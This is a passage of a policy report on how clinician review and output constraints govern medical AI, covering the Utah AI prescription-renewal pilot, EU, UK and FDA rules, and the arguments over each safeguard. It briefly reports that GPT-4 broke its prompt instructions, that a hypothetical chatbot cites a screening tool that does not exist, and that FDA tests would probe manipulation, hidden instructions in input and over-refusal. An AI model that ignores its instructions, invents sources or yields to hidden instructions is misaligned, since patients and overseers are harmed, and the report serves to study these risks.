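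The office recommended tighter constraints on some drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and possibly similar drugs from the list. Patients taking apixaban or two other drugs that prevent clots would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory results and regular physician visits. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the office wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. These proposals suggest that the original list did not exclude every drug that needs monitoring.

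#### Criticism and expansion

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter from 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the state had told the board about the agreement only after launch. They also argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works.

The state refused to suspend the pilot, citing physician review of every renewal. That was a reasonable answer to fears about immediate harm, but it does not justify the later phases, in which physicians review renewals less often or after the prescription is issued. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made much the same objection, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

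Mello also considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a renewal injures someone, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but it claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The state's AI office proposed deleting that clause and lifting the terms' cap on damages for renewals in the pilot.

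The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents about three months after the pilot launched. Using a published scale of medical risk, Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and physicians as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

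The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every refill in July, but that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. The company has also said it can adjust the system to approve more requests in response to the overcautious referrals. The state would like fewer such referrals in the long term, but "we aren't rushing to see that happen", it wrote with the five-month results. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the wider programme also included pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems had signed on.

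### Before, at or after each decision

The timing of clinician control determines which errors it can stop.

| Product | When the clinician acts | What the clinician judges | Can the clinician stop a wrong recommendation first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | Before any dose, and later if the app calls for review | The treatment plan | Only through the plan's limits |
| g-AMIE | After the interview and before the advice | Each note and message | Yes |
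| Utah, phase one | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Each renewal | Yes |
| Utah, phase two | Soon after the AI issues the renewal | Renewals already issued | No, but prompt action may limit harm |
| Utah, phase three | After the AI issues the renewal | A random sample | No |

A clinician who sets rules in advance can control hundreds of doses with a few minutes' work. They may also think more carefully about the plan than they would when reviewing their fortieth dose of the day. But they can't respond to facts that emerge later unless the software recognises them and refers the case back.

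Referral has a similar weakness after the first phase of the Utah pilot. A physician sees requests for which the AI's confidence is low, but may see a high-confidence error late or not at all.

Approval at each decision also gives the clinician a chance to catch mistakes that the software presents with confidence. It is the only one of these arrangements that fits the definition of independent review, provided the clinician actually checks the case. It also takes the most time, as the g-AMIE study found.

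Whether later review is adequate depends on how quickly an error can cause harm. A wrong insulin dose can injure a patient within hours. Renewing a blood pressure drug unnecessarily may do little damage by the next day, when a physician could still phone the patient. Renewing apixaban is riskier because a patient who has started to bleed should not take even the next tablet.

Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two, although the state's description could mean that physicians review them all. If the AI issued 10,000 renewals and 100 were wrong, a 10% sample would contain about 10 of the wrong ones. Even if reviewers recognised all 10, the check would not directly help the other 90 patients. Sampling could still reveal a pattern, such as repeated mistakes with one drug, that Doctronic could fix for future patients.

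### Two safeguards in series

When constraints act first and a clinician reviews whatever passes them, an error has to get through both to reach a patient. Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The constraints block 30 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 38 of the 950 right ones. A clinician then reviews the remaining 932 and catches 8 of the 20 errors among them, so 12 reach patients.

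The general formula is:

errors remaining = W × (1 − c) × (1 − r)

Here W is the number of wrong recommendations, c is the share that the constraints block, and r is the share of the remaining errors that the clinician catches. In this example, 50 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12.

The value of r, the share of errors that clinicians catch, must come from errors that have already passed the constraints. A maker who uses the catch rate for errors in general may underestimate how many errors remain, because those that pass the constraints may be harder to spot. If 20 errors pass and clinicians catch only 20% of them, they find 4 and miss 16.

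| Safeguards | Wrong recommendations that reach patients |
|---|---|
| Review alone, catching 40% | 30 |
| Constraints alone | 20 |
| Both, with review catching 40% of what passes | 12 |
| Both, with review catching 20% of what passes | 16 |

The catch rate could fall in this way because constraints remove the errors that clinicians find most easily. For example, a tenfold overdose exceeds the dose limit and also looks wrong to a doctor. Suppose review alone would catch 20 of the original 50 errors, but the constraints already block 16 of those. Review then catches only 4 of the 20 errors that pass the constraints, instead of 8.

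Clinicians may also become less alert because they see fewer errors. Without constraints, one recommendation in 20 is wrong, compared with about one in 47 of those that pass the constraints. A doctor who knows the software has safety limits might also assume that any dose it displays is safe.

The dependence can work in the other direction. No dose limit would catch a recommendation of gentamicin for an infant whose infection is resistant to it, but a doctor who remembered the earlier culture would. If clinicians caught 60% of the errors that passed the constraints, 8 would remain. A maker can try to encourage this by using constraints for doses and units and directing the clinician's attention to facts the software doesn't have.

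The constraints also create work for clinicians, who in this example have to decide 68 cases without the software's answer because its recommendations were blocked. More than half of those recommendations were right. If clinicians get 10% of these cases wrong, that adds about 7 errors, for a total of 19 when review catches 40% and 23 when it catches 20%. Both totals are lower than the 30 errors with review alone. At the 20% catch rate, the combination would produce more errors than review alone if clinicians got more than 14 of the 68 cases wrong, or about 21%.

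This calculation assumes that reviewers never reject a correct recommendation. The many unjustified overrules in the intensive care trial of insulin software suggest that they do. Those mistakes would also make the combination less effective.

Changing when review happens can matter more than changing the catch rate. If clinicians reviewed only a random 10% of the recommendations that passed the constraints, and did so after all 20 errors had reached patients, their sample would contain about 2 of those errors. At a 40% catch rate, they would find about one.

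The published results for these three products don't include a value for r. UpDoc's clearance involved no clinical testing, the g-AMIE study measured the effect of edits on overall quality, and Utah has reported how often physicians agreed with the AI. Utah could estimate r during phase one by adding fictional requests that the AI wrongly recommends for renewal, making sure the information given to the reviewer includes a reason to refuse each one. The share of these requests that physicians rejected would show how much protection the pilot loses when physicians stop checking every renewal.

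## How regulators rank design limits and human oversight

European device law requires makers to consider safer design before they rely on the user. If either a built-in limit or a clinician's check could prevent a wrong dose, the maker has to consider the limit first. The EU AI Act keeps that order and adds duties on human oversight. The FDA has no equivalent rule for LLMs yet, but it has published some early thinking. A few US states require clinicians to review what AI produces.

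### Safe design before warnings

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, lists three kinds of risk control in order of priority: inherently safe design and manufacture, then protective measures, then safety information and, where appropriate, user training. The EU Medical Device Regulation makes this order a legal requirement (Annex I, section 4). It gives alarms as an example of a protective measure, and warnings, precautions and contraindications as examples of safety information.

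In the insulin example, a safer design would prevent the mix-up between pounds and kilograms by taking the weight from a connected scale that reports only kilograms. If the hospital has no such scale, the software could use a protective measure, such as comparing the entered weight with the patient's last recorded weight and withholding the dose when the two differ widely. A line in the manual reminding staff to use kilograms is safety information. The maker can do all three, but it can't leave out a workable check on the grounds that the manual covers the problem.

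In the Omnipod recall, the maker sent customers a letter a week before it released the corrected software. This reversed the legal order, but it made sense in an emergency because the letter could go out before the fix was ready. The letter would have been much harder to defend as a permanent solution.

Annex I requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so the order does not always favor the strictest limit. A hard stop like the one in the warfarin trial, which delayed or prevented needed treatment in four patients, could fail that condition even if it blocked many dangerous orders.

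ISO 14971 also requires makers to verify that each risk control works. A maker can test a dose limit by entering doses above and below it. A maker that counts clinician review as a control needs evidence that clinicians find the software's errors. The FDA does not generally expect this evidence under Criterion 4.

### Where each safeguard falls in the order

The standard doesn't assign a place to clinician review or to limits on AI output, so classifying them takes some judgement.

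| Measure | Likely place in the order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR can display only two messages about disease | Safe design | The software has no way to give any other answer about disease |
| A calculator withholds doses above a maximum | Protective measure | The software can still compute a wrong dose, but the limit stops it |
| A prompt tells an LLM not to recommend doses | Disputable | The instruction is part of the product, but the LLM may not follow it |
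| The software hides its dose until the clinician enters their own | Disputable | The software enforces the step, but the clinician still has to notice the error |
| The manual tells clinicians to check every dose | Information and training | Protection depends entirely on the user |

Ordinary clinician review is closest to information and training, because the maker can explain the basis of a recommendation and teach clinicians to question it but does not control whether they do. A compulsory confirmation step is part of the device, so a maker could reasonably argue that it counts as a protective measure. However, the step doesn't protect anyone if the clinician clicks through it without considering the recommendation.

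Another standard, IEC 62304, gives makers some support for relying on clinicians. It covers the development and maintenance of medical software, and requires more rigorous development where a software failure could cause worse harm. When deciding how much rigour is needed, a maker can take account of risk controls outside the software, including health care procedures. If a pharmacist reliably checks every dose before a nurse gives it, the maker may be able to justify a lower safety class, which requires less rigorous development. The maker must still establish that the check is effective.

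Europe has changed how it treats safety information as a way to reduce risk. An annex to the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 told manufacturers not to count any risk reduction from information given to users. This instruction was based on the older Medical Device Directive, which required manufacturers to inform users of the risks that remained after other measures. The current regulation lists safety information and training among the risk controls and deals separately with telling users about remaining risks. This makes it easier to count some risk reduction from clinician review, although review still ranks below measures built into the device.

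Prompt instructions are hard to rank for a different reason. They come from the maker and apply to every user, like other output constraints, but GPT-4 broke such instructions in every emergency in the experiment by Weissman and colleagues. It would be odd to rank a prompt above an effective pharmacist's check only because the prompt is inside the product. The duty to verify each control helps, because a prompt that fails this often can't count as much of a safeguard, whatever its rank.

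EU law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Showing clinicians the sources may help a maker control risk, but it does not exempt the software from device regulation.

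### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Devices in Class IIa and higher need this assessment. Rule 11 puts most AI software for diagnosis and treatment decisions in those classes, so the Act treats most of this software as high-risk.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life, with controls in an order close to that of Annex I. Providers, the Act's term for makers, have to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add mitigation and control measures for risks they can't eliminate. They also have to give deployers, such as hospitals, information and, where appropriate, training. Providers must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined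 in advance. For an LLM, a provider might set a maximum rate of out-of-scope replies and test whether the product stays below it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on what is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
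- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A hospital insulin calculator could fairly easily meet the requirement that staff be able to disregard its output, because a nurse can give a different dose on a doctor's order. A stop button matters more for software that acts by itself. If an AI system adjusted an insulin pump every few minutes, stopping it could leave the patient without insulin, so the maker would have to work out a safe state for it to stop in.

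Article 14 is unusual in legislation for mentioning automation bias, but making overseers aware of the bias may not do much to prevent it. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, flawed advice made physicians less accurate despite their training. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require providers to show that overseers reject wrong recommendations. A provider could meet the article's wording with a clear interface and a good explanation of automation bias while clinicians missed many of the system's errors. The general duties to make oversight effective and to test risk controls should make this harder, though how much depends on how notified bodies apply them.

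Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each output. It allows oversight through measures the provider builds into the system, measures the deployer carries out, or both, in proportion to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The Act requires double-checking only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, not for medical advice. Two people must confirm a match from those systems before anyone acts on it.

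Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A junior doctor who can't overrule the software without a consultant's permission may lack the authority, and one who has 30 seconds to review each case arguably lacks the support.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices, though they were originally due to in August 2027. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk AI, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review.

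In December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, where most high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Articles 9 and 14 would then apply to devices only through rules made under device law. The order of controls in Annex I would remain, so makers would still have to consider safe design before warnings, but the specific duty to address automation bias could depend on what the Commission later adopted.

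### The UK position

Great Britain has no AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which still use the essential requirements of the old EU directives. These follow the same general order, with safe design first, protective measures next, and informing users about risks that protective measures have not removed last. The wording of that last step gives manufacturers a weaker basis for treating clinician review as a risk control than the current EU text does.

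The MHRA has addressed human oversight mostly through principles. In 2021 it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing ten guiding principles on machine learning in devices. One is that makers should focus on the performance of the clinician and the AI together, not just the model, when a person is involved in the decision. Combined performance is the right thing to measure if a maker relies on review, because an accurate model does not guarantee good decisions. The principles are not binding and set no threshold.

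The MHRA also launched the AI Airlock in 2024, a programme in which makers and regulators use real products to examine difficult regulatory questions. The pilot looked at how to explain AI predictions to clinicians and how to handle false statements in AI-written text, both of which affect whether a clinician can oversee the software. The programme is meant to inform future rules and does not exempt products from current ones. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care.

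### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA recognises ISO 14971, so US device makers also commonly follow its order of controls, which ranks clinician review below safe design. Yet clinician review can help take software out of US device regulation.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including LLMs. According to its web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and is not intended to propose or implement policy changes. The FDA also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. The paper therefore indicates what the agency is considering, but device makers do not have to follow it.

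#### Activity and consequences

The FDA outlines a way to judge risk on two axes, one of which measures what the software does and how independently. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a health care professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. For example, a risk score for a future cardiovascular event is non-directive, while a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care directs an action.

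The other axis measures how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) show why the FDA wants both axes. Software that only gives information can rank low on consequences, as when it advises using hydrocortisone for poison ivy, or high, as when it advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust long-acting insulin. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

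Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even without words such as "recommend" and "should". For example, "People with your readings often take 24 units" would probably lead many patients to take 24 units. A conversation can also drift from general information to instructions, so the FDA is considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations as well as single replies.

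Adding "talk to your doctor" does not solve this. Summaries differ on how firmly the FDA makes the point. Innolitics writes that the phrase does not make an action-directing output less directive, Hall Render writes that it "may not", and Crowell & Moring writes that the FDA is considering the question. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the point correct but asks for clearer criteria. The point itself seems right. A patient who reads a specific insulin dose at breakfast may well take it hours before any doctor is available, and the "AI Doctor" chatbot described earlier gave dangerous advice despite its disclaimer.

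#### How much credit supervision gets

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm, which ISO 14971 combines. She writes that as software becomes more autonomous, oversight falls and a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm.

This holds only as far as the supervision works. A product would have the same position on the activity axis whether its supervising clinicians caught most of its errors or very few. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA raises one possible remedy: evaluating the human and the AI as a team for some intended uses. The FDA also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it, such as a clinician's unaided judgement or a long wait for a specialist.

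The FDA also considers whether users can check the output. It may treat software for patients as riskier because patients are less able to judge whether an answer is reliable, and it raises a similar question about generalists using software in a specialist's field. Measurements and signal processing may rank higher on the consequences axis, even when they do not direct any action, because users often cannot verify them. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA considers its attention to users' clinical knowledge consistent with the Cures Act's independent-review criterion, although the two frameworks do not match exactly.

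#### Testing whether an LLM keeps to its limits

The discussion paper gives output constraints a more explicit role than the Cures Act criteria do. The FDA suggests evaluating generative AI somewhat like clinicians, with a structured assessment followed by confirmation in practice. Innolitics lists ten areas for the assessment, two of which directly concern constraints.

The scope-keeping test would check whether a product stays within its intended use when users try to manipulate it, when its input contains hidden instructions, and when a long conversation gradually moves off the subject. Refusing legitimate requests would also count as a failure, because a maker could otherwise pass by building software that refuses almost everything.

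The deferral test would check whether the product detects uncertainty and refers the decision to a clinician when it should. Presenting contested or outdated information with false confidence would count as a safety failure. A third area is emergencies, where the software could fail by reassuring a patient who needs urgent care or by sending too many people to hospital.

Some of the other areas would directly test for the errors described in this report. One covers unit conversions, implausible values, and doses based on weight and kidney function. Another, on communication, includes automation bias. For systems that carry out several steps by themselves, the FDA is interested in whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

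The assessment would cover the finished product, including its prompts, screens and interface, not just the underlying LLM. This is sensible because prompts and screens can make a weak LLM safer or a strong one worse. Makers would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance, and the people judging the results would have to be independent of both the maker and the LLM's developer. The FDA would expect the same of an LLM judge.

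Test questions cannot reveal everything about use in practice, so the FDA also describes five ways to confirm performance: tests on past patient data, running the software alongside normal care with its output hidden, consultations with actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and prospective studies. The agency doesn't expect every product to need a prospective study. If a maker relies on clinician review, running the software with its output hidden would show how often the LLM is wrong, but not how often clinicians catch the errors, because they would not see the output.

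The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if makers monitored their products more closely afterwards, for example by having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favours this trade-off. It argues reasonably that monitoring can find failures that no earlier test would predict. But monitoring finds these failures only after some patients have been exposed to them, as in the later phases of the Utah pilot.

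#### What remains open

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the two axes do not determine whether software is a device. The FDA also does not explain how positions on the axes relate to Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each position would require.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the FDA could adopt these ideas under current law. Lenz thinks the suggestions for design and premarket review appear to fit existing processes, while those for monitoring after sale may need new authority. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the whole approach would almost certainly require changes to the statute.

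The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments. Rick Abramson, who leads the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, though that does not necessarily include generative AI. Covington warns that a formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

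Regulators' decisions on individual products may set the direction before then. In 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up development and review, to two products that draft chest X-ray reports for a physician to check. The designation does not authorise their sale. MedTech Dive reports that no device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. This seems to conflict with UpDoc's claim to have the first cleared device with patient-facing LLMs, unless regulators consider the LLM outside the part of the product they cleared.

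### State laws that require a clinician to review

Criterion 4 concerns what the maker intends its software to enable. Some states put a duty on the clinician instead. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, if they act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they are using AI.

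The duty to review applies even to software unrelated to the federal exclusion, and a practitioner who never looks at the AI's records breaks it. But the duty is to review records, which is not quite the same as independently reviewing the basis of a recommendation. A doctor could confirm that an AI-written note accurately reports the examination and still accept a poor treatment suggestion without checking the evidence for it.

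Illinois has a stricter but narrower law. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, applies to therapy and psychotherapy. Licensed professionals may let AI generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans only if they review and approve them. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions or mental states, even if they review the output afterwards. Violations can bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000.

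| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US Criterion 4 | The maker, if it wants the exclusion | Software intended to let a clinician review the basis of a recommendation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider | A system that people can oversee effectively |
| Texas SB 1188 | The practitioner | Review of all records created with AI |
| Illinois therapy law | The licensed professional | Review and approval of AI-generated recommendations and treatment plans |

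The state laws close a gap in Criterion 4 by requiring the review itself. Illinois's wording would also rule out checking only a random sample of treatment plans. Utah intends to use that kind of sampling to supervise prescription renewals in the last phase of its pilot. Illinois's rule applies only to therapy, however, and the state has no such rule for prescriptions generally.

Neither state sets a minimum review time or requires anyone to measure how many errors review catches. The review requirements are also hard to enforce. A hospital's records can show that a doctor opened an AI-generated plan at 10:02 and approved it at 10:03, but an investigator would struggle to prove that the doctor had not thought about it in between. Very short intervals across hundreds of patients would be better evidence.

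## Arguments for and against accepting one safeguard alone

People who disagree about whether clinician review or output constraints alone are enough are often answering different questions. Some are asking what should exempt software from device regulation, while others are asking what should satisfy a regulator reviewing a device. A safeguard can be enough for one purpose but not the other.

### Exemption and approval

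Suppose a company sells software that suggests insulin doses to hospital doctors. If the software is exempt, the company has usually decided so itself, no regulator has seen its test results, and device law does not oblige it to report injuries. If the software is a device, the regulator can ask for evidence before sale, limit the intended use and require reports afterwards. A mistaken exemption is therefore harder to correct than a mistaken approval, because the regulator may never hear about the harm. (Approval here means any decision to let a device onto the market, including FDA clearance.)

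| | Exemption | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the software a device at all? | Is this device safe and effective enough to sell? |
| Who decides first | The maker | The regulator, or a notified body in the EU |
| What clinician review contributes | In the US, a reviewable basis is part of one of four criteria | It can count as a risk control |
| What output constraints contribute | Nothing by themselves | They can count as risk controls |
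| Evidence that clinicians catch errors | Not generally expected | The regulator can ask for it |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, argued in its October comments on the FDA's discussion paper that the FDA should first decide whether each software function meets the legal definition of a device. In its view, neither the use of generative AI nor the presence of safeguards should settle that by itself. The Chamber said the FDA could then use its two axes to decide how much evidence and risk management a device needs, but not as a new classification system.

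This would suit the Chamber's members, but the reasoning is sound. Adding a maximum dose to an insulin calculator makes it safer without changing its purpose. By the same reasoning, a maker cannot argue that its calculator is no longer a device because it has a maximum dose.

The discussion paper does little to separate whether software is regulated from how regulated software is evaluated, since it mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote, according to Mondaq. Clinician review matters to both questions. According to another Mondaq article, one factor the FDA already considers when it evaluates software is how far a professional can independently evaluate and act on the output. Letting clinicians review the basis for an output can therefore help take one product out of regulation and count in favour of another that remains regulated.

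When evidence shows that clinicians miss errors, the FDA can ask a device's maker for a test. For exempt software, it can only interpret the exemption criteria more strictly, unless Congress changes the law or the Secretary issues an order against a particular function. Congress did at least require a report on the risks and benefits of the software it excluded. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* records that hospitals contributed their views for it.

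### The case for relying on clinicians

The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). The Cures Act goes further than recommending review and comes closest to accepting it as sufficient. It excludes software from device regulation if the software meets all four of the Act's criteria, one of which is that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition wants the FDA to apply that exclusion to more software.

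The argument starts from the fact that clinicians have years of training and a licence that a board can take away. They also know things that never reach the software, such as an earlier urine culture that grew resistant bacteria. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that a professional may be better placed than a patient to recognise a questionable response and compare it with other clinical information.

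Clinicians also routinely work with fallible sources. Guidelines go out of date, colleagues misremember, and textbooks contain misprints. The FDA does not approve textbooks before doctors may consult them, because society trusts doctors to judge their contents. If software displays a textbook's dosing protocol and cites the source, it seems odd to regulate the software more strictly than the textbook.

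The main argument against accepting clinician review alone is that a regulator can't verify it before a product goes on sale. A licence shows that a doctor can review a recommendation, but not that they will. The same software may go to a specialist with 20 minutes per patient and to a nurse with two. Duke Health's *Comment* describes an article by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that lists four things clinicians need for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A maker can supply much of the knowledge, but the hospital largely controls the time and authority. A regulator that accepts review alone therefore relies on conditions that neither it nor the maker can guarantee.

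Clinician review can also exist in name only. Xu imagines a primary care clinic that uses an LLM chatbot to assess suicide risk. Clinicians are nominally in charge, but the clinic assigns a review only when the chatbot's rating exceeds a threshold, and clinicians have accepted 99% of its low-risk ratings over the past year. The chatbot rates a patient as low risk, citing a screening tool that does not exist, and the patient dies by suicide. This clinic is least likely to review the patients who most need it, those whom the chatbot has wrongly rated as low risk, even if the 99% acceptance rate means that the chatbot was nearly always right.

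The comparison with textbooks is weaker than it first appears, because a textbook gives a rule that the doctor must apply, whereas software can give an answer for a specific patient and so remove the step in which the doctor has to think. Doctors also cannot detect some faults from a single case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment. Makers do not always disclose what a reviewer would need to know. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with data on the racial make-up of their datasets.

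Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* accuses makers of using clinician review as a "crutch" to shift risk from their products to users. It adds that review may get worse over time, because doctors who depend on software can lose the skills they need to check it, and each new product gives them more output to check. Checking 60 recommendations a day at one minute each takes an hour. Hardian advises device makers and cites one of its own clients as a better model, so it has an interest in products that need less review. Its concern about workload is still reasonable, since makers usually sell these products as a way to save time.

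### Price's proposal

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), the law professor W. Nicholson Price II describes three levels of oversight. Bodies such as the FDA review products centrally, hospitals check them locally, and the clinician in the room has to make sure that the software works for the patient. Price argues that clinicians are poorly prepared for that last task and that policymakers have given them too much responsibility for it.

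In an interview with Michigan Law, Price adds that there may be no suitable clinician to check the software's answers. If software can do a job that normally needs an ophthalmologist, but an ophthalmologist must confirm every answer, a clinic without one gains nothing from it. HIFA's *The Lancet*, which reposts extracts from a Lancet article, raises a similar concern about low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians may have extraordinarily large numbers of patients and little time for oversight.

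For the short term, Price advises giving clinicians clear, limited roles. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking whether the result is right, and a hospital should decide which job it wants the clinician to do. It should also monitor the clinician and the software together.

In the long term, he wants some software to work without constant oversight. The Regulatory Review reports that he urges the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI to test products as independent tools, with minimal clinician oversight, for use in places with little medical expertise. After a product goes on sale, experts would audit random samples of its output.

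Suppose software gives wrong advice to 50 of every 1,000 patients. In a trial at a teaching hospital, specialists catch 60% of these errors, so 20 remain. At a rural clinic, hurried staff catch 10%, so 45 remain. A regulator who relied on the trial would expect 20 uncaught errors per 1,000 patients at the clinic, less than half the real number.

A test in which nobody corrects the software gives the figure of 50 directly. If the regulator considers 50 acceptable, the maker can sell to both sites, and any review makes patients safer. If only 20 is acceptable, the regulator can restrict the product to hospitals with specialists. This reasoning assumes that the two sites have similar patients and that clinicians don't make matters worse by rejecting good advice, though some do.

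IDx-DR's study in primary care shows that such a test is practical for narrow software. It is less clear how to run one on an LLM that answers almost any question.

The proposal would also be a poor fit for software that nobody should follow on its own. A list of rare diagnoses can help a doctor even if most of its items are wrong for a given patient. The list would look dangerous if tested as an independent tool, and requiring it to pass would keep it from doctors who can use it well. Price's approach makes most sense for software intended for places that have no experts, or whose experts are unlikely to check its output.

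Audits after sale find errors only after the software has given its advice. Auditing a random sample is still better than waiting for reports, because it looks for errors that nobody has noticed. Price observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Even when AI has obviously injured a patient, the FDA does not always receive a report, and problems such as worse performance for particular groups do not fit the usual reporting system.

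Some makers in Europe already sell products that work roughly as Price suggests. Oxipit, the client that Hardian names, makes a Class IIb tool that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and removes them from radiologists' lists, while a person regularly audits a sample. Hardian Health encourages other makers to gather enough evidence to claim that clinicians can "rely" on their software instead of reviewing it, and cites Skin Analytics as a company that has done so. In the United States, a maker that made this claim would probably lose the exclusion, because Criterion 4 covers only software that clinicians are not meant to rely on primarily. A maker that tells clinicians to check every answer can escape device regulation even if few of them do.

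### The case for relying on constraints

Few people argue outright for the opposite position, that output constraints are enough in general. Regulators have come close to accepting it for particular products, such as UpDoc, whose limits provide much of the protection for patients once a clinician has chosen the settings.

The best argument for output constraints is that a regulator can test them before sale, and they then work the same way for every user at any hour. Device regulators judge products, and a constraint is part of the product, whereas hospitals and licensing boards oversee how carefully doctors work. Constraints can also protect patients who use software at home, where no clinician is present.

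However, passing the test shows only that the constraint works against a hazard someone foresaw. Gentamicin for the infant with a resistant infection would still pass every dosing check. Each added check also risks blocking the right treatment, as the warfarin alert did.

A regulator can overlook this second kind of harm if it counts only dangerous answers. Software that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would never miss a stroke, but it would fill emergency departments with people who should have stayed at home. The Chamber asks the FDA to consider the harm from sending too many patients for care as well as the harm from sending too few.

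Nor do constraints always work alone. A maker who relies on referral still relies on clinicians, only for fewer and often harder cases.

The claim that regulators can test constraints is also much weaker for LLMs. According to RAPS, the FDA warns in its discussion paper that generative AI has so many possible inputs and outputs that testing a representative sample may not be feasible. Weissman and colleagues found that prompts failed badly in simple tests. The case for constraints alone is therefore strongest for software with a few fixed answers or a numerical output, and weakest for the products that regulators find hardest to judge.

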